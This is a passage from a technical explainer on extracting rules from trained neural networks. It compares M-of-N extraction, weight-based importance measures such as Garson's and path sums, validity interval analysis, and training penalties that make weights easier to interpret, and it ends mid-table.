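They code true as 1 and false as −1. A template for "at least M of N" then has a weight of p or −p for each of the N conditions (−p if the condition is "is false"), a weight of zero for every other input, and a threshold of

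(2M − N − 1) × p

If k of the N conditions hold, they add k × p and the rest subtract (N − k) × p, so the sum is (2k − N) × p. This exceeds the threshold exactly when k is at least M. For "at least 2 of 3", for example, the threshold is zero, and the sum is p when two conditions are true and −p when only one is.

For each template, a formula gives the value of p that brings it closest to the real weights. The program picks the closest template and reports the misfit:

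misfit = (squared distance between template and weights) / (squared length of the weights)

Both quantities include the threshold. For Z, the unit with three weights near 6.1 and four near 1.1, switching to the −1 and 1 coding halves all the weights and changes the threshold to −0.4. The closest template is "at least 2 of {A, C, F}" with p = 3.03. The squared differences add up to 1.39 and the squared weights to 28.99, so the misfit is 4.8%. MofN produces the same rule, but this method needs no training examples or retraining, and the misfit measures how far the weights are from the ideal pattern.

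There are 393,660 possible M-of-N rules for a unit with ten inputs and more than 46 billion for one with twenty. Because the program builds its templates from the largest magnitudes, as mentioned earlier, it has to check only 30 and 110, respectively. Ranking by weight is harmless here because it only proposes candidates, and the misfit decides how many inputs to keep. (This shortcut doesn't work if false counts as 0.)

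Alexander and Mozer compared the accuracy of their networks and rules on unseen or complete sets of cases, averaged over ten sets of starting weights:

| Problem | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| MONKS, first problem | 100% | 100% |
| MONKS, second problem | 100% | 100% |
| MONKS, third problem (with errors in the training data) | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Party membership from votes in the US Congress | 95.7% | 95.9% |
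| Breast tumours, benign or malignant | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Promoters | 94.2% | 87.6% |

On most problems, the rules were almost as accurate as the network. In the second MONKS problem, the network had one hidden unit for "at least 2" and another for "at least 3", and the rules combined them into "exactly 2". However, the paper doesn't report fidelity, which is how often the rules and the network agree. For the congressional votes, the accuracies in the table are consistent with agreement anywhere from 91.6% to 99.8%.

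The promoter rule is simple but 6.6 percentage points less accurate than the network. Its only condition is that at least 5 of 13 listed nucleotides are present. Alexander and Mozer accepted that Towell and Shavlik's method would usually be more accurate, but argued that people sometimes want the nearest simple description rather than a precise one.

### Weighted rules are hard to read

Much of MofN's accuracy on promoters comes from rules that step 6 could not simplify. Five of the nine are still in weighted form. One of the shorter ones compares the following sum with 10:

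4.0 × (matches with TTGAT) + 1.5 × (matches with TCC) − 1.5 × (matches with RGAGG)

Each term counts how many nucleotides in the pattern appear at the right positions, and R stands for either A or G. Three matches with the first pattern give 12, which is enough unless two nucleotides from the last pattern are also present, which lowers the sum to 9. A reader has to do this arithmetic for every combination. Alexander and Mozer questioned whether such rules are fully symbolic. Towell and Shavlik called their promoter rules "somewhat murky", but pointed out that they are far easier to understand than 3,000 connections. They also noted that biologists already use tables of weights much like these.

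### The clustering distance is arbitrary

MofN stops joining groups at a distance of 0.25, which is an arbitrary value. Multiplying a step unit's threshold and all its weights by ten doesn't change its output. But weights of 6.0 and 6.2 become 60 and 62, which are too far apart to join, so MofN produces a different and longer rule for the same unit. The templates don't have this problem, because their misfit is a percentage.

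The result can also depend on details of the clustering program. Suppose the program measures distances between group averages in the unit with weights of 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1. The two weights of 3.3 join first, and 3.5 and 3.1 are both 0.2 away from them. If 3.5 joins next, the average rises to 3.37, so 3.1 is 0.27 away and stays outside. If 3.1 joins next instead, 3.5 stays outside. A program that measures the distance to the nearest member would put all four together.

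One remedy is to choose the grouping distance by checking how it affects the network's answers. *NeuroRule* (1995) groups the activations of hidden units instead of their weights. It puts each new value into the nearest group if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one. It uses a limit of 0.6 because this was small enough to preserve the network's accuracy and large enough to leave only a few groups. The same check would work for weights, but it would have to be repeated for every network.

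### When there are no groups

Grouping can't help much when the weights are evenly spread. The earlier unit with weights of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and a threshold of 17.5 has gaps of 1 between neighbouring weights, so at a distance of 0.25, MofN forms seven groups of one connection each. If the training examples show that every input sometimes matters, MofN removes nothing. Describing the unit then takes 17 conjunctive rules, well over the limit of five, so the extracted "rule" is the original unit with all its weights.

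A larger distance would force the weights into groups, but it would also treat inputs as interchangeable when they aren't. Template matching makes a similar compromise. The closest template for this unit is "at least 3 of the five largest inputs", with a misfit of 11%. It agrees with the unit in 118 of 128 cases (92%), which is good for such a short rule. But it gives x1 and x5 the same importance, although x1 decides the answer more than twice as often, and it leaves out x6 and x7.

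Setiono (2000), in *Extracting M-of-N rules from trained neural networks*, changed the network so that large weights have more similar effects. All inputs are −1 or 1, and each weighted input passes through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, before it reaches the hidden unit. A weight of 2 then has an effective strength of 0.96, a weight of 3 has 0.995 and a weight of 5 has 0.9999. Differences between large weights almost disappear, which suits rules that count how many conditions hold. Small weights keep most of their differences: 0.2 stays at about 0.2 and 0.5 becomes 0.46. A unit with many small weights can therefore still lack clear groups.

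M-of-N rules can also be learned without examining the weights. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, learned them from the network's outputs on chosen inputs and found this more efficient than searching for them. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) returned to M-of-N rules for image networks, noting that researchers had largely forgotten them. It describes such a rule as a unit whose weights are all 0 or 1 and whose threshold is M. In these terms, every grouping method tries to replace a complicated unit with a much simpler one, and it can succeed only if some simple unit gives nearly the same outputs.

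## Why can a weight that stands out still mislead?

A rule based on the largest weights can be badly incomplete or wrong even when one or two weights are far larger than the rest and the cut-off looks obvious. Within a single unit, the reason may be the threshold, the scale of an input or how the inputs vary in the data. In a network with hidden units, an input's influence also depends on the weights in later layers.

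### A small weight that counts as much as a large one

Suppose a unit has three true-or-false inputs, x1, x2 and x3, with weights of 49, 49 and 2, and a threshold of 50. A gap method would keep only x1 and x2, because their weights are more than 24 times that of x3. But the three inputs are interchangeable. No single weight reaches the threshold, and any two together exceed it, since 49 + 49 = 98 and 49 + 2 = 51. The rule IF x1 is true AND x2 is true THEN the unit is on always holds, but it covers only two of the four cases in which the unit is on. It misses the two in which x3 is true and only one of x1 and x2 is true.

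This example comes from the theory of voting power. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) describes three voters who have 49, 49 and 2 votes and need 51 to win. Any two of them form a minimal winning coalition, a group that wins but would lose if any member left. For a unit with positive weights, these coalitions correspond to guaranteed rules with no unnecessary conditions. A voter's absolute Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, is the share of the other voters' possible combinations of choices in which that voter decides the result. The previous sections counted the same thing for inputs. All three voters have an index of one half.

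Small changes in the threshold can alter the inputs' influence even if the weights stay the same. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008) gives an example with weights of 8, 7 and 2, where a sum of at least 9 wins. Raising that requirement to 10 or 11 gives two different patterns:

| Sum needed | The unit is on when | Settings decided by x1 (weight 8) | By x2 (weight 7) | By x3 (weight 2) |
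|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | any two inputs are true | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 10 | x1 and at least one other are true | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 11 | x1 and x2 are true | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Methods that use the threshold can handle this problem. A full search finds all three rules for the unit with weights of 49, 49 and 2. Alexander and Mozer's template matching also picks a rule that is exactly right, "at least 2 of 3", but its misfit is 31%, only slightly lower than the 33% for "x1 and x2". A poor match between weights and template therefore doesn't always mean a poor rule.

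### Changing the units of measurement

Suppose a unit switches on a fan if

1.8 × (temperature in °C) + 1.5 × (number of people) > 40

Temperature has the larger weight. If the thermometer shows Fahrenheit instead, the same unit becomes

(temperature in °F) + 1.5 × (number of people) > 72

and the number of people now has the larger weight. Both versions always give the same answer. At 20 °C, which is 68 °F, each needs at least three people in the room.

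In *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 2 of 7*, a guide for an internet discussion group, Sarle (2002) states that changing the weights and thresholds can undo any rescaling of the inputs and leave the outputs exactly the same. In practice, the scale can still affect what a network learns, because it affects how fast training goes and where it gets stuck.

The usual remedy is to standardise the inputs before training. Sarle describes two common ways to do this, which are to give every input a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or to make every input run from −1 to 1. The two methods can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose one input has a weight of 10 and is true in 1% of cases, and another has a weight of 4 and is true in half of them. If we rescale both to a standard deviation of 1 and adjust the weights to keep the outputs the same, the weights become about 1 and 2. If we instead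 rescale both to run from −1 to 1, the weights become 5 and 2. The rankings differ because the first method accounts for how much an input usually moves the sum, while the second accounts only for how much it can move the sum.

### A large weight on an input that hardly varies

The difference matters most when an input is almost always the same. Suppose a unit has weights of 10, 4 and 4 and a threshold of 13. In the data, x1 is true 99% of the time, x2 and x3 are each true half the time, and all three are independent. When x1 is true, either of the others is enough to switch the unit on. When x1 is false, the sum can't exceed 8, so the unit is off.

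The large-weight heuristic would give the rule IF x1 is true THEN the unit is on, which has a fidelity of 75%. The rule IF x2 is true OR x3 is true THEN the unit is on ignores the largest weight but has a fidelity of more than 99%. This is because x1 is true in nearly all cases, where it just lowers the threshold from 13 to 3.

But every guaranteed rule for this unit includes x1. If x1 means "the applicant's identity has been verified", someone checking how the network handles fraud needs to keep x1 in the rules, even though a summary of typical decisions can leave it out.

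### Correlated inputs

When two inputs nearly always have the same value, training can divide the weight between them in many ways. In the extreme case, x2 is an exact copy of x1. These three units then give the same sum for every case in the data:

| Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Weight of x3 | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | x3 matters most |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | x1 matters most and x2 is irrelevant |
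| 10 | −4 | 4 | x1 matters most and x2 counts against the answer |

Together, x1 and x2 always contribute 6 when true, but their individual weights show only how training happened to divide that total. If x1 were true and x2 false, the pair would contribute 3, 6 or 10, depending on the unit. Sarle similarly says that a network with redundant inputs only has to be accurate for the combinations that occur in its training data, and that it rarely works well on new cases that break the pattern.

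Correlation also affects importance scores that don't come directly from weights. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) trained networks on simulated data with 1,000 inputs, once in the ordinary way and once with a method that counts some training examples more than others to reduce the effect of correlations. It then scored the inputs by how strongly the networks responded to them. In every simulated scenario, the second method separated relevant from irrelevant inputs better. It had no such clear advantage in predictive accuracy, so a network can predict well even when its importance scores are poor.

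### Hidden units that cancel an input

In a network with hidden units, an input can have the largest weights in the first layer and no effect on the answer. Here is a small example:

| Unit | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Threshold | On when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 10 | 4 | 12 | x1 is true and x2 is true |
| h2 | −10 | 4 | 2 | x1 is false and x2 is true |

The output unit has a weight of 10 from each hidden unit and a threshold of 5, so it is on when either hidden unit is on. Exactly one hidden unit is on when x2 is true, whatever the value of x1, and both are off when x2 is false. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule IF x2 is true THEN the output is on.

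Both hidden units depend on x1, so a rule extracted from either one should include it. The effect of x1 disappears only when the output unit combines the two hidden units. A decompositional method that chains and simplifies the rules would show this, but one that ranks inputs by their first-layer weights would put x1 first.

### Inputs with no fixed direction

An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Switching x1 to true turns the output on if x2 is false and off if x2 is true, so no single signed number can describe the effect of either input. If all four cases are equally common, neither input alone is evidence for or against the answer, and the rule "IF x1 is true THEN the output is on" has a fidelity of 50%.

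The correct description takes two rules: IF x1 is true AND x2 is false, and IF x1 is false AND x2 is true. Each input must be true in one rule and false in the other. A method that gives each input only one condition per class can't produce both rules, however accurately it measures importance.

### The same network with different weights

Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) activation function, which outputs a unit's net value if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the net value by 10 also multiplies the output by 10, so dividing the outgoing weight by 10 restores the original result.

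Suppose a hidden unit has weights of 2 and 1, a threshold of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. When both inputs are true, its net value is 2, and it contributes 6 to the next layer. If we multiply the weights and threshold by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the net value becomes 20, but the contribution is still 6. The same rescaling works with any positive factor and any inputs, and we can apply it to each hidden unit separately. It preserves the ranking of inputs within a unit, but makes comparing weights across hidden units meaningless, because we can make any unit's incoming weights the largest in the network without changing any output.

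On a support forum of the statistics software company SAS, the user rboire proposed measuring each input's importance by adding up its absolute first-layer weights. Wendy Czika of SAS replied that the company did not generally advise this, because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. Her colleague Brett Wujek added that a first-layer weight is only a small part of a complicated function. He recommended training a decision tree on the network's outputs instead, which is a pedagogical method.

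### Measures that combine the layers

Several measures are meant to account for later layers. Baba's causal index, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues trace to the 1990s, is the sum over paths used in the earlier loan example. Its sign is intended to show whether the input raises or lowers the output, and its magnitude how strongly. One can then write rules such as IF x2 is large THEN the output is large.

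Olden and Jackson proposed the same calculation in 2002 as the connection weights method. For a network with one hidden layer, it is

path sum of input i = Σ (weight from i to j × weight from j to the output)

added up over all hidden units j. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) shows how to extend it to deeper networks by working back from the output one layer at a time. The paper also points out that the method ignores every threshold and activation function and doesn't use the data.

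Ignoring the activation functions does no harm if they are linear, because the network is then a single weighted sum. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that the coefficients of this sum show the inputs' contributions directly. For a network with S-shaped or ReLU units, the path sums are at best an approximation.

Garson's measure, from 1991, uses magnitudes without signs. It works out each input's share of the weights into a hidden unit, multiplies this share by the magnitude of the unit's outgoing weight, and adds up the results:

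Garson score of input i = Σ (|weight from i to j| / total magnitude of weights into j) × |weight from j to the output|

Dividing by the total for all inputs turns the scores into percentages. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses this version. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) gives another, in which the outgoing weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* describes the original measure as omitting the outgoing weights and calls the version that includes them a modification. Two studies that report "Garson's" importance may therefore have calculated different quantities.

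### How the measures do on small networks

Path sums give the right conclusion for the network whose two hidden units cancel x1, but Garson's measure does not. The path sum is 10 × 10 + (−10) × 10 = 0 for x1 and 4 × 10 + 4 × 10 = 80 for x2. Garson's measure gives x1 71% of the importance and x2 only 29%, because it drops the signs that make x1's two paths cancel.

But raising the threshold of h2 from 2 to 5 keeps that unit always off, because the sum into it is never more than 4. The output is then on only when x1 and x2 are both true, so the two inputs matter equally. The path sums don't include thresholds, so they are still 0 and 80, and reading rules from them would miss an input that every "on" case requires.

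In the loan network from the first section, Garson's measure does better. A steady job and a missed payment each decide the answer in 4 of the 16 settings of the other facts, and the remaining three facts in 2 of 16:

| Fact | Settings decided (of 16) | Path sum | Garson's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 4 | 100 | 24% |
| Owns home | 2 | 110 | 19% |
| Has savings | 2 | 100 | 17% |
| Missed a payment | 4 | −100 | 24% |
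| Has guarantor | 2 | 100 | 17% |

Unlike the path sums, Garson's measure correctly ranks the two indispensable facts highest. But only the path sums show that a missed payment counts against the applicant.

Exclusive-or defeats the path sums completely. Three networks with two hidden units can all compute it and give different results. In each one, the output threshold is 5:

| Hidden units | Weights from hidden units to output | Path sum of each input |
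|---|---|---|
| "x1 and not x2", "x2 and not x1" (weights of 10 and −10, thresholds of 5) | 10, 10 | 0 |
| "At least 1", "both" (weights of 10, thresholds of 5 and 15) | 10, −20 | −100 |
| "At least 1", "both" (weights of 10, thresholds of 5 and 15) | 20, −16 | 40 |

Depending on the network, both inputs seem irrelevant, seem to count against the answer, or seem to count in favour of it. Garson's measure gives each input 50% of the importance in all three networks. That split is correct, but it doesn't show that the effect of one input depends on the other.

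The results are reversed for ReLU networks. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves path sums unchanged, because the products stay the same, but it changes the version of Garson's measure that includes outgoing weights. Suppose one hidden unit has weights of 3 and 1 from x1 and x2, another has weights of 1 and 3, and both have an outgoing weight of 4. Each input then gets 50%. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights and threshold by 10 and reduce its outgoing weight to 0.4, the scores become about 30% and 70%, although the network's output is the same. The version without outgoing weights stays at 50% each, but it also gives an input full credit for reaching a hidden unit that has no effect on the output.

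### What simulation studies found

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, criticised an earlier comparison of eight methods because it used real ecological data, for which nobody knew the true importance of the inputs. They used artificial data with known relationships instead. The rankings from the connection-weights method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true rankings, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. Garson's measure, the most widely used in ecology at the time, did worst.

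Another simulation study, Fischer's *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (2015), found the opposite: Garson's measure did better than connection weights in every sample. Fischer argued that most earlier comparisons had the same methodological flaws and designed the new simulation to avoid them.

The conflict is not very surprising, since either measure can do better on small networks. If the simulated relationships are close to linear, path sums should do well, because they are exact for linear networks. If an input's effect changes direction, positive and negative paths can cancel, and Garson's measure may do better. An average over simulations therefore depends heavily on which relationships the researchers chose to simulate.

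There is evidence that weights can carry useful information. *Determining the saliency of input variables in neural network classifiers* (1997) compared a weight-based measure with a traditional statistical method for choosing inputs, also on simulated data, and found that the weight-based measure identified the significant inputs quite well. In the study of dye decolorisation mentioned above, connection weights and the modified Garson measure gave the same ranking. But two such measures can agree and still both be wrong, for example if an input's scale inflates its weight.

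In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) measured the importance of inputs without using the weights. They replaced one input at a time with random values and measured how much this changed the network's predictions. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and correlated relationships, the method ranked the inputs correctly every time and did as well as or better than connection weights. It also requires no assumptions about the network's structure.

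All these simulations compare the rankings with the relationships in the data, not with what the network has learned. If a network relies on the wrong input, a measure that correctly ranks that input as important gets a lower score. The studies therefore test something closer to accuracy than to fidelity.

Sarle was sceptical of this literature. In the guide, the answer to "How to measure importance of inputs?" refers readers to a separate article and a bibliography, and advises "don't believe everything you read in those papers". Czika cited that article in her reply on the SAS forum for its discussion of the problems with weight-based importance. There is still no agreed standard. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses connection weights across several layers, but notes that none of the available methods is considered a gold standard.

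### Which problems remain

The examples above suggest the following comparison, with random replacement added as a method that doesn't read weights:

| Problem | Garson's measure | Path sums | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold makes a small weight decisive | Not solved | Not solved | Solved |
| Measurement scale | Not solved | Not solved | Solved |
| An input hardly varies | Not solved | Not solved | Solved if the random values come from the data |
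| Correlated inputs | Not solved | Not solved | Partly solved |
| Hidden units cancel an input | Not solved | Solved if units are nearly linear | Solved |
| Exclusive-or | Shows that both inputs matter | Not solved | Shows that both inputs matter |
| ReLU rescaling | Solved only without outgoing weights | Solved | Solved |

The measures that read weights mostly help with problems between layers. They don't fix problems within a single unit, because they use the same weights and ignore the thresholds and the data. One can reduce the effect of scale by multiplying each path sum by the input's actual value, as the innsight paper suggests for explaining single cases. This works for a change from metres to feet, but not from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the two temperature scales have different zero points. In the fan example, 20 °C would score 36, but the same temperature entered as 68 °F would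 score 68.

Random replacement only partly solves the problem of correlated inputs, despite the good results of Kemp and colleagues. If x2 is a copy of x1 and has a weight of zero, replacing x2 doesn't change the network's output. The network doesn't use x2, but x2 can still be related to the answer.

None of these measures gives a rule, either, so a rule built from the top of any ranking still needs checking.

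### Checking a rule through all the layers

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, introduced a way to prove that a rule holds for a whole network. Validity interval analysis gives every unit a range of possible activations and narrows these ranges until they either settle or contradict each other. To check a rule, it looks for a counterexample:

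1. Restrict the inputs to the values that satisfy the rule's conditions. An input that the rule doesn't mention can take any value from 0 to 1.
2. Assume that the rule's conclusion is false. If the rule predicts that the output is on, restrict the output to values that count as off.
3. Work forwards. Use the ranges in one layer to calculate the lowest and highest possible net value of each unit in the next, and narrow that unit's range if possible.
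4. Work backwards. Use the ranges in the later layer to rule out values in the earlier one.
5. Repeat this for all layers. If no possible values remain for some unit, there is no counterexample, and the rule is proved.

Each calculation uses linear programming, a technique for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum within given limits. The activation functions are curved, but because they always rise, a range of activations can be converted into a range of net values, which keeps the calculation linear.

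In the network where two hidden units cancel x1, we now use logistic activations and count an output above 0.5 as on. To check the rule IF x2 is true THEN the output is on, we set x2 to 1, let x1 range from 0 to 1, and assume that the output is off. Working forwards, each hidden unit has a net value between −8 and 2, so its activation is between 0.0003 and 0.88. Working backwards, the output is off only if the two activations add up to at most 0.5, so neither can exceed 0.5. This requires x1 to be at most 0.8 for h1 and at least 0.2 for h2.

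A counterexample would therefore need an x1 between 0.2 and 0.8. If x1 can only be true or false, no counterexample exists and the rule holds. If x1 can take values in between, the rule is false, because at 0.5 both hidden units have an activation of about 0.05 and the output is off. A ranking by weights would suggest x1 as the condition, but it would not show that the right rule depends on whether x1 can take intermediate values.

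Thrun tested the method on a network that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. Some positions are unsafe because the arm would hit the table. The program started with a single arm position, whose class is easy to confirm, and widened the range of each joint angle as long as it could still prove the rule. One result was:

IF the second joint angle is at most 90.5° AND the third is at most 27.3° THEN the position is safe.

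The rule began with ten limits, an upper and a lower one for each of the five joints, and the program was able to remove eight of them. What remained covered 17.1% of all possible joint settings. Rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions were much narrower:

| Rules extracted | Share of joint settings covered |
|---|---|
| First 10 | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 61.6% |
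| First 10,000 | 84.4% |

(The paper's text says 11 rules cover more than half of the settings on average, which doesn't fit these figures.) These percentages measure coverage, not fidelity, since a rule is certain to match the network wherever it applies. But the boundary is curved and each rule describes a box-shaped region, so no finite number of rules can cover everything.

Validity interval analysis accounts for the thresholds, activation functions and signs in every layer, so cancellation, exclusive-or and rescaling can't lead it to accept a false rule. But it doesn't account for how often different inputs occur. For instance, it would require x1 as a condition in the rule for the unit where x1 is true 99% of the time. Thrun notes that the method can also handle conditions on weighted sums of inputs, so a user could specify that two inputs are always equal, but not that they usually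 are.

The method is slow because it has to solve many linear programs for each rule. It can also fail to prove a true rule, because it analyses each layer of weights separately and so may include combinations of activations that could never occur together. Some such limitation is expected, because checking that a rule is guaranteed to hold is a hard problem for networks with hidden units.

Proving rules also requires a source of candidate rules. Thrun suggests learning them from the training data with a decision tree. A ranking of weights could also supply them, and a misleading ranking would then waste time but couldn't lead to a false rule being proven. The proven rules may still be too long to read. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that there would ever be a way to turn every network into a compact and accurate set of rules.

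## Can training make weight size a reliable guide?

Ordinary training reduces only the network's errors. If two sets of weights give the same answers, it has no preference between them, even if one has a few large weights and many zeros and the other has hundreds of middling ones. Researchers can create a preference by adding a penalty on the weights to the quantity that training reduces:

total error = classification error + λ × penalty

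The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

### Weight decay

The most common penalty, weight decay, is the sum of the squared weights. Huynh's *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation* uses it to keep weights from getting too large and notes that it helps networks do well on new cases. Every training step shrinks each weight by a small percentage. A weight grows back only if that reduces errors, so useless weights shrink towards zero.

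Useful weights shrink too, by an amount that depends on how much error they prevent. Suppose the classification error is lowest when a weight w is 4, and grows as a × (w − 4)² on either side. The total error is then lowest at

w = 4a / (a + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the weight settles at 3.64 if a is 1, at 0.36 if a is 0.01, and at zero if a is zero. Without the penalty, the weight would be 4 whether a is 1 or 0.01, although it prevents far more error when a is 1.

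Weight decay partly solves the earlier problem of an input that has the largest weight but is true in 99% of cases. The unit's threshold can replace most of that input's contribution, so weight decay shrinks its weight with little loss of accuracy. But the weight also shrinks if the input is a rarely needed safeguard, such as an identity check.

The effect of weight decay also depends on the units of measurement. A distance in kilometres needs a weight 1,000 times as large as the same distance in metres does, so its penalty is a million times as large. The inputs therefore need comparable scales before training starts.

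### Two identical inputs

A squared penalty has another drawback when inputs are redundant. In the previous section's example, where x2 is an exact copy of x1, any two weights that add up to 6 give the same answers, so only the penalty decides between them. Since w2 = 6 − w1, it is

w1² + (6 − w1)² = 2(w1 − 3)² + 18

This penalty is lowest when both weights are 3. It is 18 for weights of 3 and 3, 36 for 6 and 0, and 116 for 10 and −4. Weight decay makes the division predictable, but it also makes the shared signal look weaker than it is. A third input with a weight of 4 would rank first, although the pair has a combined weight of 6. With ten copies, each would have a weight of 0.6, and a cut-off might drop them all.

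The 1995 system *NeuroRule* used a penalty with a second part that levels off. For each weight, it is

ε1 × βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε2 × w²

The first part rises steeply near zero and then approaches ε1, so it roughly counts the weights that are not zero. With β = 10, for example, weights of 3 and 3 add about 1.98 × ε1 to the penalty, while 6 and 0 add about 1.00 × ε1. The squared part is still smaller for 3 and 3, so ε1 must be more than about 18 times ε2 for training to put the whole weight on one input. It is then a matter of chance which input keeps the weight, so a rule that names x1 could just as well have named x2.

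### Pruning and retraining

Setiono and Liu write in *NeuroLinear* that this penalty is meant to make relevant and irrelevant connections differ in magnitude, so that a program can remove the small ones. NeuroRule multiplies each input weight by the hidden unit's outgoing weights and removes the connection if even the largest product is small. This avoids judging a connection by its first-layer weight alone. If no product is small enough, the program removes the connection with the smallest one. It then retrains the network and repeats these steps until accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

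Retraining matters because small weights can add up. The researchers guarantee that removing a single connection leaves correct answers correct, but the program can remove many connections in each round. However, FERNN, which skips retraining, produced similarly small and accurate decision trees.

The earlier example, with 17 of 386 connections left and four rules plus a default, was one of eight artificial problems. For three of the eight, the rules exactly matched the formula behind the data. On unseen records, the pruned networks were more accurate than the decision-tree program C4.5 on three problems, equally accurate on one, and 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate on the other four. The networks had been more accurate before pruning, which continued until accuracy approached the chosen limit of 90%.

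Setiono and Liu applied a similar procedure to data on 297 patients with and without heart disease. The pruned network had two hidden units and ten connections, and it correctly classified 86% of the training patients and 80% of the others. Two rules and a default reproduced its accuracy on both sets. One hidden unit received only the patient's sex, while the other received seven inputs through weights with magnitudes between 0.61 and 1.76. All seven inputs appear in the rules as a weighted sum. Training had separated the connections the network needed from those it didn't, but it had not produced a clear ranking of the rest.

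### Pushing weights to −6, 0 or 6

Blasig's *GDS* goes further with a penalty that pushes every weight to −6, 0 or 6. The inputs and hidden activations are close to 1 for true and −1 for false, so each nonzero weight contributes 6 or −6, and the sum is a multiple of 6. Because GDS also pushes the threshold to 3 or −3, the net value is always at least 3 away from zero. The hyperbolic tangent of 3 is 0.995, so the unit is always clearly on or off.

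For instance, suppose a unit has a threshold of 3 and three inputs, each with a weight of 6 and a value of +1 when true or −1 when false. Its net value is −21, −9, 3 or 15 when 0, 1, 2 or 3 inputs are true, so the unit is on when at least 2 of the 3 are true. Equal weights make it impossible to rank the inputs, but they help here because they lead directly to an M-of-N rule.

The penalty has two branches:

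- For a weight with a magnitude below a cut-off, it is the distance to zero.
- For any other weight, it is the distance to 6 or −6, depending on the sign.

The cut-off starts at 1.5 and the weights start between −0.5 and 0.5, so at first the penalty pulls every weight towards zero. A weight escapes this pull only if reducing the classification error pushes it past 1.5. GDS then gradually lowers the cut-off. It increases λ only while the classification error stays below a set tolerance, so that the penalty doesn't prevent the network from learning the task. Few weights that passed the cut-off fell back below it.

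Blasig's main test was the splice-junction problem. The network began with about 5,000 parameters and ended with 61 nonzero weights and three active hidden units. Its error on unseen examples was 6.75%, compared with 6.77% for ordinary backpropagation, 6.32% for KBANN and 10.56% for a decision-tree program.

Five rules describe the whole network, whereas SUBSET needed 364 for Towell and Shavlik's networks. Three of the five are for hidden units and two are for the classes. One hidden unit is on when the five nucleotides after the possible junction match GTAXG in at least three of the four positions other than X, which can be any nucleotide. The rule for the start of a superfluous stretch requires this unit to be on, and the rule for the end requires it to be off.

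GDS did less well on a second problem, which was to predict from 14 economic time series whether German interest rates would rise or fall over the next six months. After training, 90% of the weights were zero, and the error was 25%, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. But the test set contained only about 45 of the 226 months of data, so the difference amounts to roughly two predictions. Blasig acknowledged that the restrictions on the weights are severe and could make some tasks harder to learn.

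### Letting the weights form their own groups

*The connectionist scientist game*, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues cite, describes an early method that extracts rules, writes them back into the network and continues training. The method assumes that each unit has one group of large weights and one group of zeros. This fits a unit with seven equal weights, but not one that needs two sizes of weight, such as the earlier unit with weights of 6.1 and 1.1 when its threshold is 10.3.

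Soft weight-sharing allows several groups and lets training find their values. Nowlan and Hinton proposed it in 1992. As *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) explains, the method treats the weights as draws from a mixture of bell curves. A weight's penalty is low near the centre of a curve and high between curves:

penalty = −ln(p1 × density of curve 1 + p2 × density of curve 2 + …)

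Here p1, p2 and so on are the shares of the weights that belong to each curve. Suppose one curve is centred on 0 and has 80% of the weights, another is centred on 3 and has 20%, and both have a standard deviation of 0.2. The penalty is then −0.5 for a weight of 0, 0.9 for a weight of 3, and 27.4 for a weight of 1.5. Training adjusts the centres, widths and shares along with the weights, so the groups can form at whatever values suit the task.

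Craven and Shavlik trained networks in this way before applying MofN. The resulting rules were more accurate than those from C4.5 and about as easy to read. Removing unneeded conditions afterwards made the rules simpler and more accurate on new cases.

The method can fail if its settings are poorly chosen, because the curves may collapse. Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017) revived it for another purpose, reducing the memory needed to store a network, in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*. They retrained networks with it so that many weights became zero and the rest shared a few values.

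### Fewer rules without fewer weights

Clear weights are not the only thing that makes rules short. Huynh used a penalty that pushes the hidden activations for different examples apart, so that they gather near 0 and 1. The same extraction procedure then ran on networks trained with and without this penalty. Both versions used weight decay, and the figures are averages over 100 runs:

| Data | Rules without the penalty | Rules with it | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Input weights left without | Input weights left with |
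|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 70 | 42 | 85.2% | 85.5% | 53 | 55 |
| Yeast proteins | 91 | 75 | 51.9% | 52.0% | 17 | 18 |
| Nursery applications | 192 | 137 | 87.9% | 87.5% | 43 | 45 |
| Splice junctions | 567 | 268 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 240 | 441 |

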